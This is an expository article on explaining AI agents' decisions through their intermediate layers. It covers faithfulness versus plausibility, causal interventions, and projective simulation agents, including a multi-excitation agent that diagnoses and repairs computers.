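# Intermediate layers as step-by-step explanations of an agent's decisions

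## What it takes for an internal step to explain a decision

An intermediate-layer explanation accounts for an artificial agent's decision by naming the internal steps between its input and its action. An agent is a program that takes in information about a situation and responds with an action. Many agents work out the response in stages. If people can attach a meaning to each stage, they can read the stages in order as a chain of thought. This approach is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make such programs' decisions understandable.

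Suppose a program that repairs computers receives two symptoms, slow performance and no internet connection. An element labelled "malware" becomes active in a middle layer, and the program then selects the action "run antivirus". LeMaitre, Krumm and Briegel (2024), in *Multi-Excitation Projective Simulation with a Many-Body Physics-Inspired Inductive Bias*, built an agent of roughly this kind, whose middle layer represents a suspected cause before the last layer selects a remedy. A technician might tell a customer that the program ran the antivirus because "it suspected malware". That explanation is correct only if several things are true of the program, and seeing the label become active before the action is not enough to establish them.

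### Layers, excitations and activations

A layer is a group of internal elements that receives activity from the previous group and passes activity to the next. The repair agent has one layer for symptoms, one for suspected causes and one for remedies. An excitation marks an element as active, which means its concept is in use at this step. People name the elements. Inside LeMaitre and colleagues' agent, "malware" is the number 22 and "run antivirus" is the number 14, and the words are stored in a table that the agent never uses.

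Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most strong game players, also have layers, but their elements hold numbers instead of the repair agent's simple marks. Each element typically multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it holds for one input or one word. Usually nobody has labeled the positions in that list. A concept may correspond to a single number or to a pattern across hundreds of them, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that some of a network's concepts have no natural human description.

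### Where an explanation comes from

The technician's answer comes from inside the process, because it names an element active while the agent was deciding. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls explanations of this sort "intrinsic", where the agent's policy (its rule for picking an action in each situation) is readable by design.

A language model can explain its decision in a written chain of thought, which is a series of reasoning steps that it produces as text before its answer. Given the same two symptoms, it may reason in a few lines that the cause is malware, then answer "run antivirus". These lines can affect the decision because the model takes its earlier words as input for the next ones. They can also omit other influences on the answer, because the model computes every word by passing activations through its layers, and the reader sees only the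 words.

An outsider can also fit an explanation after the agent has decided. One common method trains a surrogate, a simple, readable program such as a short decision tree, to imitate the agent's choices. The tree might contain the branch "if slow and offline, run antivirus" and agree with the agent 98 times in 100, even though the agent never carried out any step like that branch. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) therefore treats such explanations as candidate claims and tests them by changing a symptom, running the agent again and checking whether the decision changes.

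### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that papers on explanation had long conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing.

Suppose the repair agent also receives each machine's inventory number. It was trained on computers from an office where a virus had spread, and all their inventory numbers began with 7, so it now runs the antivirus on any machine whose number begins with 7. "Because the inventory number begins with 7" is a faithful explanation of that decision, but most customers would find it implausible. They would more readily accept "because a slow machine with no connection may have malware", which is false because the agent based its decision on the inventory number.

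Asking people whether an explanation seems good therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep such judgements out of tests of faithfulness, because anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the program and need no explanation. They are equally wary of measuring faithfulness by how well people perform when given an explanation. Their example is a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect how the system reached its answer.

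*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a test that avoids this problem. An observer predicts what the model will do on a related input, with and without the explanation, and a faithful explanation should improve the predictions. This is a reasonable check on whether an explanation carries information about behaviour, but it is too weak for a sequence of steps, because the imitation tree would also pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the explanation's intermediate states closely match the model's activations, layer by layer. The claim that the agent went through "malware" on its way to the antivirus is a claim of explanatory faithfulness.

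An explanation read from inside the agent has an advantage because its parts belong to the agent. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that this is not enough, and that a claim that a system is inherently interpretable needs the same testing as any surrogate. Their example is attention, the set of weights that governs how much a language model draws on each word of its input. Researchers treated those weights as a ready-made explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

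### Why honesty belongs to the account

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri et al., 2022) divides every explanation into evidence, which is objective information taken from the model, and an interpretation, which is the meaning people give to that evidence. The excitation on element 22 is evidence, which the technician interprets as "it suspected malware" with help from whoever wrote the table of labels. The excitation itself is not a claim, so only the account that somebody presents to a reader can be honest or dishonest.

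American credit law similarly makes the lender responsible for explaining its decisions, even when the model is opaque. A lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

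A chain of steps can be faithful and still mislead the person reading it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examined text classifiers built in two parts. A selector highlights some words of a text, and a predictor receives only those words and gives the verdict. Researchers had called the highlights faithful because the predictor provably saw nothing else. Yet the selector can decide the verdict itself and signal it to the predictor through the positions of the highlights, for example by highlighting words near the beginning for one verdict and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to recover the verdicts from these positions alone. On film reviews, where guessing is right half the time, they succeeded 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another. This does not prove that the predictors used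 such a signal, but nothing in the design ruled it out, so a reader could not safely assume that the highlighted words were the reasons for the verdict.

An explanation can leave out details and still be honest. "It suspected malware" omits the probabilities and most of the system's workings, which a customer doesn't need. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) sensibly allows an account to be coarse as long as it doesn't assert reasons that the explained system does not support.

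### Four questions for any displayed step

Call an explanation honest, then, if it passes four questions, about meaning, cause, completeness and report.

The question of meaning is whether the element represents the property named in its label. If element 22 becomes active for every slow machine, including old ones and overheating ones, "slow" would be a better label than "malware". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can get the property wrong. Under the third condition, an element that represents a suspicion of malware must be able to become active on a clean machine. An explanation of a mistaken diagnosis can therefore still be honest. Labels are sometimes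 wrong in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss networks that people assemble from named building blocks, in which other researchers found blocks whose behaviour did not match their names.

To test whether an element causes a decision, one has to change the element and see how the decision changes. Removing "malware" should make the agent less likely to choose the antivirus, and adding it should make that choice more likely. If adding it led the agent to replace the motherboard, the element would affect the decision, but not in the way its label implies. Meaning and cause are closely tied, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) combines them in one definition. Under that definition, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

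An explanation is incomplete when information that helps decide the outcome bypasses the displayed step. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review whose writer found a history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only by its length. The selector judges the review negative because the word "Iran" was associated with negative reviews in its training data, and then passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The reader sees an innocent misreading and never learns that "Iran" determined the verdict. Information can bypass a step in many ways in a language model, because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers also use. A signal from the input can therefore pass a given layer unchanged. Barez and colleagues count incompleteness among the main limits of research on the insides of networks, since an analysis may correctly identify one component that supplies a fact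 but miss others that contribute to the same answer.

The last question, report, is whether the displayed sequence is the one that occurred. The repair agent draws each step at random according to learned probabilities, so the same two symptoms can lead through "malware" in one run and "software damage" in another. A display that always shows the most probable route is therefore wrong whenever the agent takes a different one. Written explanations carry a similar risk, which *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures by comparing the concepts that influence a model's answer with those its explanation mentions.

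### What an intervention adds to a correlation

Much of the evidence about internal layers begins as correlation. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) stresses that the model may not rely on it when making a prediction.

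We can find out by intervening. In the simplest form, which Geiger and colleagues call a hard intervention, the experimenter fixes an element at a chosen value, overriding whatever normally sets it, and lets everything after it run as usual. This is easy to do with the repair agent, since a person can add or remove excitations by hand in the middle of a deliberation.

Suppose a shop logs 1,000 repairs. In 400 of them the computer has both symptoms, and the "malware" element is active in exactly those 400. The agent runs the antivirus on 360 of the 400 (90 per cent) and on 60 of the other 600 (10 per cent). The element and the action are strongly correlated, but at least four differently wired agents would produce this same log, and we can tell them apart only by intervening. The table gives the expected number of antivirus runs.

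| What drives the choice of antivirus | 400 machines with both symptoms, as logged | The same 400, "malware" removed | The other 600, as logged | The same 600, "malware" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The element alone | 360 | 40 | 60 | 540 |
| The symptoms directly, past the element | 360 | 360 | 60 | 60 |
| Both, with effects that add up | 360 | 240 | 60 | 240 |
| Either one, each enough by itself | 360 | 360 | 60 | 540 |

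These agents look the same in the log because the element and the pair of symptoms always occur together there. Removing the element while keeping the symptoms distinguishes them. If the element alone drives the choice, the antivirus rate falls from 90 to 10 per cent. If the symptoms act directly, the rate doesn't change, and "it suspected malware" describes something that happened but didn't affect the choice.

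In the agent whose effects add up, the base rate is 10 per cent, the element adds 30 points and the direct route adds 50. Removing the element eliminates 120 of the 360 antivirus runs, so "partly because it suspected malware" would be a fair explanation, while "because it suspected malware" would be incomplete. Graded answers like this are probably normal. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will likely never be found, and they recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

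Even a clean result has two limits. First, an intervention on the element does not settle what the element means. The figures in the table would be the same if it really stood for "slow and offline", so distinguishing the two meanings requires machines that have malware without those symptoms, or the symptoms without malware. Second, an experimenter can force a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its reaction may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. One remedy is the interchange intervention, which sets an element to the value it would have on another real input.

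The agent for which either route is enough poses a harder problem. Removing its "malware" element doesn't change the decision, but adding the element is enough to produce it. Established measures of faithfulness differ in a similar way. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's support for its decision drops when one deletes the parts of the input that the explanation picks out, and sufficiency measures how much support is left when one keeps only those parts. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace the conflict to what an explanation is taken to claim. "It suspected malware" is false of this agent if it means that the agent would have acted differently without the suspicion, but true if it means that the suspicion was enough to lead to the antivirus. The technician should tell the customer which is meant.

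## Projective simulation: a decision as a walk of excitations

The repair agent belongs to a family of learning programs whose internal steps are unusually easy to record. Briegel and De las Cuevas proposed the original design in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (2011). A projective simulation (PS) agent stores pieces of experience in a network. To make a decision, it starts a single excitation that moves through the network, at random but along trained routes, until it reaches an action. The name refers to the agent trying out possible developments internally before it acts. According to *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019), the agent builds these developments from snippets of its own experience, without a ready-made model of its surroundings.

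### Clips, edges and h-values

Briegel and De las Cuevas call the network's nodes "clips", as in film clips. A clip can hold a short sequence of percepts (things the agent senses) and actions, though in most of their examples it holds only one percept or action. Directed edges connect the clips, and each edge has an h-value, a weight that training changes.

A decision starts when something the agent senses excites the matching percept clip. The excitation jumps along one of the edges leaving that clip, jumps again from wherever it lands, and stops at an action clip, whose action the agent then carries out. The probability of jumping from clip j to clip k is

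p(k|j) = h(j,k) / Σₘ h(j,m)

where the sum runs over every clip m that an edge from j leads to. If two edges leave a clip with h-values 3 and 1, the excitation takes them 75 and 25 per cent of the time.

Some PS agents use the softmax rule, which replaces each h in this formula with e^(βh). The number β controls how strongly the largest weight dominates. Softmax depends on the differences between weights, not on their ratios as the plain rule does, so it also works with negative weights. With β = 1, the weights 3 and 1 give probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent. Calculating how likely a step was therefore requires both the weights and the rule.

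*Interpreting Quantum Learning Models via Stochastic Processes* (Fankhauser, Fiderer and Briegel, 2026) traces the meaning of clips to how people construct them and their role in the network. Sensors excite the percept clips and action clips trigger real actions, so both kinds are unlikely to be mislabeled. A clip in between typically stands for a remembered percept or action, or for a combination of several. Single steps are also easy to explain, because the next jump depends only on the currently excited clip and the weights of its outgoing edges, not on the path the excitation took to get there. Quantum versions of PS generally lose this property.

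### Learning from rewards

Briegel and De las Cuevas tested their agent on the Invasion Game. A robot guards a row of doors against an attacker, who shows an arrow and then moves one door to the left or right. The robot has to learn what the arrows mean. All its h-values start at 1, so at first it guesses and blocks the attacker half the time. Every successful block adds 1 to the h-value of the edge that the excitation used.

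The agent also forgets. After each round, every h-value moves a fraction γ of the way back to its starting value. Forgetting helps when the world changes. When the attacker reversed the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds, agents with a larger γ adapted sooner. But forgetting also limits how well the agent can perform. For a reward of 1 and γ = 1/50, Briegel and De las Cuevas's approximate formula gives the rewarded edge a long-run weight of about 24.8, against 1 for the other edge, so the agent still moves the wrong way about 4 per cent of the time.

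Some rewards arrive late. Mautner, Makmal and colleagues (2013), in *Projective simulation for classical learning agents*, dealt with this by giving every edge a second number, its glow. Crossing an edge sets its glow to 1, and the glow then shrinks by a fraction η each round. The full update rule is

new h = h − γ(h − h₀) + R·g

where h₀ is the starting value, R the reward and g the glow. Take an edge with h = 5 and h₀ = 1, a forgetting rate of 0.1, η = 0.5 and a reward of 2. If the excitation has just crossed the edge, its weight rises to 6.6. If it last crossed the edge one round earlier, the weight rises to 5.6, and if it never crossed the edge at all, the weight falls to 4.6.

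In one test, two ships arrive one after the other. Blocking the first earns 1 point, but letting it through makes it possible to earn 5 by blocking the second. Random choices earn 1.75 points per game on average. Agents without glow mostly took the single point. Agents with η = 0.5 earned more, but lowering η to 0.25 reduced earnings because edges from earlier games were still glowing when unrelated rewards arrived.

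### One action, several paths

An excitation can often reach the same action by different routes. The probability of taking one particular path is the product of the probabilities of its jumps, and the agent's policy adds up all the paths that end in the same action:

P(a|s) = Σ over all paths from s to a of [ p(c₁|s) × p(c₂|c₁) × … × p(a|cₙ) ]

Mautner and colleagues wrote the policy in this form, with extra factors for the links to sensors and motors, and Fankhauser and colleagues still use it.

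Suppose a percept s leads to two intermediate clips, m1 with h = 3 and m2 with h = 1. From m1 the excitation goes to action a or action b with equal probability. From m2 it always goes to a.

| Path | Probability | Expected number in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| s → m1 → a | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 375 |
| s → m1 → b | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 375 |
| s → m2 → a | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 250 |

The agent chooses a with probability 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625. Of the 625 decisions for a, 250 (40 per cent) went through m2. A display that always shows the more common path, through m1, will show the wrong path for that 40 per cent, even though its weights and policy are exactly right. Under softmax with β = 1 at the first jump, the share through m2 would be about 21 per cent.

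The program has to draw every clip anyway, so it can avoid this mistake by saving the list. In this small network the saved path is also complete. Only the excitation travels from percept to action, so the percept can influence the action only through m1 or m2.

One optional feature of PS makes the record longer. Briegel and De las Cuevas let the agent tag each percept-action pair according to whether it was rewarded the last time. If a walk ends in an action without a good tag, the agent can drop it and start again from the percept, up to R walks in total. If each walk has probability p of finding the rewarded action, and that action already has a good tag, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R. For p = 0.6 and R = 2 this is 0.84, of which 0.24 comes from second attempts. In 29 per cent of successful decisions, a display of the last walk alone would therefore omit the action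 that the agent first reached and rejected.

Intermediate clips can speed up learning. In another version of the Invasion Game, the attacker used red arrows for 200 rounds and then switched to blue ones. Briegel and De las Cuevas added edges between arrows of the same shape, so the excitation could jump from "blue left arrow" to "red left arrow" and then to the move the robot had already learned. Robots with these edges learned the blue arrows faster than robots without them. "The blue arrow reminded it of the red one" is a fair description of such a walk. If the edges between arrows grow too strong, though, the excitation can bounce between red and blue before it reaches a move. In one setting, the walks came to spend an average of about 1.4 steps among the arrows.

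Many PS agents have no intermediate clips. *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025) used PS to find good ways to search for a target, with one layer of states connected directly to one layer of actions. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) describes the same arrangement and classes PS as a tabular method, meaning that the agent in effect looks up its weights in a table. Such an agent's deliberation path is a single jump from what it sensed to what it did, so the path is an accurate record of the decision but explains very little.

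### The path taken and the history of the weights

"Why did the agent do a?" can be a question about this decision or about the agent's training. The saved path explains this decision by showing that the excitation went from s to m2, and from m2 to a. There is no further explanation for why it went to m2 rather than m1 this time, because the program drew a random number and m2 had a one-in-four chance. Explaining why m2 had that chance requires looking at the agent's training.

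Mautner and colleagues note that the network at any moment reflects the agent's past actions and rewards. However, different histories can produce the same edge weight. Without forgetting, an edge whose weight has risen from 1 to 3 may have earned two rewards of 1 or a single reward of 2. Glow makes the history harder to recover because it also gives an edge part of the credit for later actions.

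An edge can gain weight from a walk that never crossed it. When the robot succeeds by way of the red arrow, Briegel and De las Cuevas's rule strengthens the edges on that route and also adds 1 to the weight of the direct edge from the blue arrow to the move. If the robot later uses the direct edge, its path won't include the red arrow. That path accurately records the decision, but some of the edge's weight came from the association with red.

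Answering the question about training requires a log of the training. LeMaitre and colleagues suggest saving a snapshot of the network at every training step, so that people can see how its edges change. The snapshots would show only which experiences strengthened an edge, so the path of each decision still has to be saved separately.

### Thoughts made of several facts

LeMaitre and colleagues give the example of someone who is hungry, has at least 100 dollars, has no time to cook and knows of a good restaurant nearby. Going out to eat makes sense because of all four facts together. A PS agent with a clip for each fact can't represent this, since its one excitation can be on only one clip at a time. Visiting the four clips in turn doesn't help, because each jump depends only on the current clip. Once the excitation has reached "good restaurant nearby", the hunger no longer affects the next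 jump.

The designer could instead create one clip for the whole combination. That works, but the number of clips grows exponentially with the number of facts. Four facts have 15 possible combinations, and 20 facts have 1,048,575. The agent also has to learn about each combination from scratch, even when it differs from another in only one unimportant fact. And since the combination is a single clip, nobody can remove the money from it to see whether the money mattered.

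Multi-excitation projective simulation (MEPS) allows several clips to be active at once. LeMaitre and colleagues call the set of active clips an excitation configuration. In place of ordinary edges they use hyperedges, each of which leads from one set of clips to another set and has its own h-value. One deliberation step goes as follows:

1. The agent collects all the hyperedges that start from the current configuration.
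2. It turns their h-values into probabilities, with either the plain rule or softmax.
3. It draws one hyperedge at random, and the set at the end of that hyperedge becomes the next configuration.

The steps repeat until the agent reaches a configuration that its designers have matched to an action. Rewards, forgetting and glow work as before, except that they now apply to hyperedges.

This freedom requires many trainable weights. A memory with |V| clips has 2^|V| − 1 non-empty configurations. If a hyperedge can lead from any configuration to any other or back to itself, the agent has (2^|V| − 1)² trainable weights. With 10 clips, that is 1,046,529 weights, and with 20 clips it is about 1.1 trillion. An agent this unrestricted is equivalent to an ordinary PS agent with one clip for every combination, so it too must learn about each combination separately.

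### A limit on how many excitations interact

LeMaitre and colleagues took their remedy from physics, where complicated behaviour usually arises from many interactions that each involve only a few particles. Their restricted agent allows only certain types of transition, each written as a pair (i, o). A transition of type (2, 1), for example, takes excitations from two clips, puts one on another clip, and leaves any others where they are. If a transition puts an excitation on a clip that already has one, the clip keeps just one, because an excitation only marks that the clip's concept is in use.

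The weights now belong to these small transitions. At each step the agent considers every permitted transition whose starting clips are all active, regardless of which other clips are active, and draws one of them. LeMaitre and colleagues prove that the number of weights then grows at most in proportion to |V| raised to the largest permitted value of i + o, so the growth is polynomial instead of exponential as before.

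The saving depends heavily on the cutoff. With 20 clips and only one-to-one and two-to-two transitions, the agent needs at most 36,290 weights instead of 1.1 trillion. If up to five excitations may go in and up to five come out, it needs about 471 million. LeMaitre and colleagues guess that a total of around ten excitations would be enough for a wide range of problems, since people seldom combine more than a handful of facts in one thought. Even so, such an agent would be large unless its designers also ruled out most transitions in advance.

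The restricted agent can learn faster because it shares weights across situations. For example, the weight on the transition from "hungry" and "no time to cook" to "eat out" applies whether or not the person also has money, so one reward changes the agent's behaviour in situations it has never met. A weight used in a decision may therefore come from experiences that had only two facts in common with the current situation.

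Designers often arrange the clips in layers and allow transitions only from one layer to the next, which LeMaitre and colleagues call a feed-forward arrangement. Suppose "hungry", "no time to cook" and "100 dollars" are active in the first layer, and the agent draws the transition from "hungry" and "no time to cook" to "eat out" in the second layer. "100 dollars" remains active in the first layer. It cannot combine with "eat out" in the next step, because the clips that start a transition must all be in the same layer, but it can move forward by itself and combine with other clips later.

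Leftover excitations can make a deliberation very long. If every transition turns one excitation into two, an agent with 11 layers may need 1,024 steps or more to clear them all. LeMaitre and colleagues don't expect this to matter in practice, but they define two stricter variants. In the first, the agent must clear the earliest layers first, which keeps the number of steps below the total number of clips. In the second, the agent immediately discards every excitation that wasn't involved in the transition, so an agent with D layers never needs more than D − 1 steps. The repair agent uses the second variant.

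In the variant where leftovers stay, the list of active clips includes facts that played no role in the step just taken, such as the 100 dollars. Discarding the leftovers removes these facts, but the display still doesn't show which facts the agent used. If it goes from "hungry, no time to cook, 100 dollars" to "eat out", the agent may have used hunger alone or hunger together with the lack of time, since either transition would leave the same clip active. The program should therefore save the transition it drew at each step as well as the configurations before and after it.

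### The Invasion Game with Distraction

LeMaitre and colleagues changed the Invasion Game to test how the cutoff affects learning. In each round, the defender sees three random digits from 0 to 9, v1, v2 and v3, and has to block one of two doors. The correct door is a = (v1 + v2) mod 2, which is door 0 if the first two digits add up to an even number and door 1 if they add up to an odd number. The third digit is a distractor that doesn't affect which door is correct.

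Each round excites three clips, one for each digit, and one transition then leads straight to a door. The agents differed in how many digits a transition could use.

| Digits used per transition | Trainable weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 | Never solved the game |
| Two | 2 × 3 × 100 = 600 | Learned to play perfectly, and fastest |
| Three | 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 | Learned to play perfectly, but more slowly |

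The reward was +1 for a right answer and −10 for a wrong one. All weights started at 1, the agents used softmax with β = 1, and forgetting and glow were switched off. Training lasted 10,000 rounds, and each learning curve is an average over 50 agents. LeMaitre and colleagues also ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of every action in every situation. It did slightly better than the three-digit agent but worse than the two-digit agent.

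The one-digit agent could not do better than chance. Whatever v1 is, v2 is equally likely to be even or odd, so knowing only one digit leaves the odds between the doors at fifty-fifty. The agent's path might be "the first digit is 3, so door 1", which would accurately describe how it decided, though the reason would not help it choose the right door.

The two-digit agent starts with six transitions to draw from in each round, since there are three pairs of digits and two doors. A pair that includes v3 is right only half the time and earns −4.5 on average, so its weights fall until the agent uses practically only the transitions from the pair v1 and v2.

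The three-digit agent learns each combination quickly, because one mistake lowers a weight from 1 to −9 and reduces the chance of repeating the mistake to about 1 in 22,000. But it has 1,000 combinations to learn, and after 1,000 random rounds about 37 per cent of them will not have come up.

LeMaitre and colleagues also tried a harder version with ten doors. The attacker announces a door, and the first two symbols together determine whether it goes there or to the next one. The two-digit agent again learned fastest, with 1,800 weights against 4,000 for the three-digit agent. The one-digit agent, with 240 weights, settled near one of the worst possible strategies. This is odd, because it could have chosen the announced door every time, which under the game's rewards would earn −4.5 per round on average, compared with −9.3 for choosing doors at random.

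LeMaitre and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the weights change. Even the better choices lose points on average, so their weights tend to fall as the agent keeps trying them, although a correct choice raises them temporarily. The weights of untried choices don't change. A low weight may therefore mean that the agent has tried a move often, not that the move is worse than the others. Someone who explained the agent's behaviour by saying it had found that believing the attacker was a poor strategy would be misreading the weights. An observer who knows the rules would describe the game as deception, but the agent has no clip that represents being deceived.

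### An irrelevant digit in the displayed reason

LeMaitre and colleagues compared their agents by reward and did not examine the explanations that the agents' paths would give in these games. The argument here is an analysis of how the agents work in the simpler game with two doors.

Suppose the digits are 3, 4 and 7. The first two add up to an odd number, so the right door is door 1, and both successful agents choose it. The two-digit agent's path is "first digit 3, second digit 4, so door 1". The three-digit agent's path is "first digit 3, second digit 4, third digit 7, so door 1". This second path is a true record of the agent's decision, but it includes a digit that has nothing to do with the right answer.

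Whether the 7 helped to cause the decision depends on how we test it. If we replace the 7 with any other digit, the fully trained agent still chooses door 1. If we remove the excitation for the third digit, the agent can't choose at all, because each of its transitions starts from three clips. So the agent needs some third digit to find the weight it will use, but after full training it doesn't matter which digit that is.

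The three-digit path therefore describes the mechanism faithfully but is misleading as a reason, since most people who read "because the digits were 3, 4 and 7" will assume that the 7 affected the decision.

They may be right partway through training. An agent that has met 3, 4, 7 but never 3, 4, 2 will choose door 1 for the first and guess for the second, so the third digit does affect its choice. With more training this dependence disappears, but the displayed path for 3, 4, 7 stays the same, so the path doesn't show which stage the agent has reached.

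Decision trees have the same weakness, although people often regard them as the model of a readable program. A tree reaches its decision by checking a series of conditions, some of which may be unnecessary. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) counts a condition as redundant if the other conditions on the path still guarantee the decision without it. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) concludes that trees without redundant conditions should be extremely rare in practice.

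The test also works on the three-digit agent. Dropping "third digit 7" leaves 3 and 4, which lead to door 1 with all ten third digits, so the condition is redundant. Dropping "second digit 4" leaves 3 and 7, which can lead to either door. A better explanation would be "the first digit was 3 and the second was 4; the agent also read the third, but any other digit there would have given the same door". The path alone doesn't show what the other third digits would have done, so checking this explanation takes nine more runs of the agent. The number of runs grows quickly as each thought includes more facts.

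Shortening the explanation to "because the sum was odd" would also be wrong, because that is the rule of the game and neither agent has a clip for odd or even. The two-digit agent has learned the right door for each of the 100 pairs of first and second digits. If its training had left out the pair 3 and 4, it would have to guess when it saw that pair, whereas an agent that had learned the rule would choose door 1.

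## The computer-repair agent and its middle layer

In the games with doors, one transition leads directly from the digits to the action, so there is no intermediate thought to read. LeMaitre and colleagues built the repair agent to show a longer deliberation. In its task, called Computer Maintenance, a customer brings in a broken computer, and the agent plays the technician. It has to work out what is wrong, choose a repair and explain both.

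### One repair, step by step

The first layer has a clip for each of ten symptoms, such as "no internet", "strange noises" and "blue screen". The middle layer has clips for five components (processor, storage drive, motherboard, power supply and operating system) and five causes (physical damage, software damage, malware, a faulty part and an unconnected part). An active middle state always includes at least one component and at least one cause, so it amounts to a hypothesis about what is wrong and where. The last layer has the five components again, along with four fixes: replacing components, installing missing software, cooling the computer and running the antivirus.

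LeMaitre and colleagues wrote 44 scenarios. Each one lists the symptoms, the components involved, the causes and the right fixes, and serves as an answer key. In one scenario a clumsy owner has dropped the computer. The fall damaged the motherboard, which caused a software error in the storage drive. The error led to physical damage in the drive, and this damaged the motherboard further. The visible symptoms are disappearing files and marks on some components. A successful repair goes like this:

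1. The program excites the clips "files disappearing" and "visible markings on components".
2. The agent draws a transition to the middle layer. It excites "motherboard", "storage drive", "physical damage" and "software damage", and the program discards the excitations on the symptoms.
3. The agent draws a second transition, which excites "motherboard", "storage drive" and "replace components" in the last layer.
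4. The program compares the path with the answer key. Everything matches, so the episode ends and the agent receives the symptoms of another scenario.

If anything fails to match, the agent updates its weights and tries again with the same symptoms. Episodes took from one to about 800 tries.

The explanation therefore has only two transitions, and it leaves out part of the scenario that LeMaitre and colleagues imagined. The four active clips in the middle layer don't represent which component has which kind of damage, or that one kind led to the other. If a technician told the customer that the trouble started in the motherboard and spread to the drive, that account would come from the scenario, not from anything the agent represents.

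### Two rewards and an answer key

Ordinary PS applies one reward along the whole path. LeMaitre and colleagues warn that in an agent with intermediate layers this tends to lose the information from the percept, so they split the reward in two. The hypothesis reward changes only the weights from symptoms to hypotheses, and the plausibility reward changes only those from hypotheses to remedies. In the table, n is the number of fixes in the answer key.

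| What the program checks | Weights it changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hypothesis match the key? | Symptoms to hypothesis | +5 for a match, −10 otherwise, and up to −1 for naming too many items |
| Does the remedy match the key? | Hypothesis to remedy | +5 for a match, −10 otherwise, and up to −4 for naming too many items |
| Do both layers name the same components? | Hypothesis to remedy | +1 if they do, +0.25 if the hypothesis only has extra ones, −2 otherwise |
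| Do the fixes suit the suspected causes? | Hypothesis to remedy | +0.3/n for a fix that does, and a penalty of up to −4/n |
| Does everything match the key? | Both | +15, and the episode ends |

The two checks against the key train the agent to give the diagnosis and repair listed there. The penalties for extra items discourage it from naming as many components and causes as its design allows. The check on components trains it to repair the parts it has blamed. For the check on fixes, LeMaitre and colleagues specified by hand which causes justify each fix. Replacing components is justified if the suspected cause is physical damage or a faulty part, but not if it is malware alone.

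Splitting the reward also makes the search manageable. The agent can form 375 hypotheses and 250 remedies, so at the start of training it has a 1 in 93,750 chance of choosing a particular pair. With the split reward, the agent earns 5 points for a correct hypothesis even when the remedy is wrong, so it can learn to form the right hypothesis before it has found the right remedy.

One complete success nearly determines the first half of the agent's decision, the transition from the symptoms to the hypothesis. All weights start at 1, and the agent uses softmax with β = 1/2. A first success adds at least 20 to the weight of that transition. Even if every competing transition still had its starting weight, the agent would then choose the successful one about 95 per cent of the time.

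### What training achieved

LeMaitre and colleagues compared three agents. The first was the smallest MEPS agent that can solve all 44 scenarios, which may combine at most two symptoms, three components, two causes and two fixes. The second was a standard PS agent without these limits. The third was a Q-learning agent rebuilt with the same layers, so it also picks a hypothesis and then a remedy. A step in the table is one complete repair attempt, and the figures are averages over 50 agents.

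| Agent | Trainable weights | Steps over 600 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted MEPS | 114,375 | about 16,766 |
| Standard PS | 1,429,968 | about 35,817 |
| Layered Q-learning | 1,429,968 | about 115,261 |

The restricted agent needed more episodes than the other two to approach the best possible reward, but far fewer steps, because its early episodes were much shorter. By the end it usually found the right path on the first try. It was slower in real time because its code runs less efficiently. Its advantage is that it makes fewer wrong repairs while learning, which would matter in a real shop.

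Layered Q-learning probably did badly because it always takes the option with the highest value and doesn't explore, so it adapts poorly to new scenarios. LeMaitre and colleagues stress that the Q-learning agent's deliberation isn't a random walk through clips and so lacks the meaning that a MEPS path has. This seems too strong for the labels, because that agent also passes through a state labelled "malware" on its way to the antivirus, and it learned to do so from the same answer key. The layered design and the reward make the middle layer readable, even without a random walk.

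All these results concern reward and speed. LeMaitre and colleagues report no trial on scenarios left out of training, no study of people reading the explanations, and no experiment measuring how changes to the middle layer affect the remedy.

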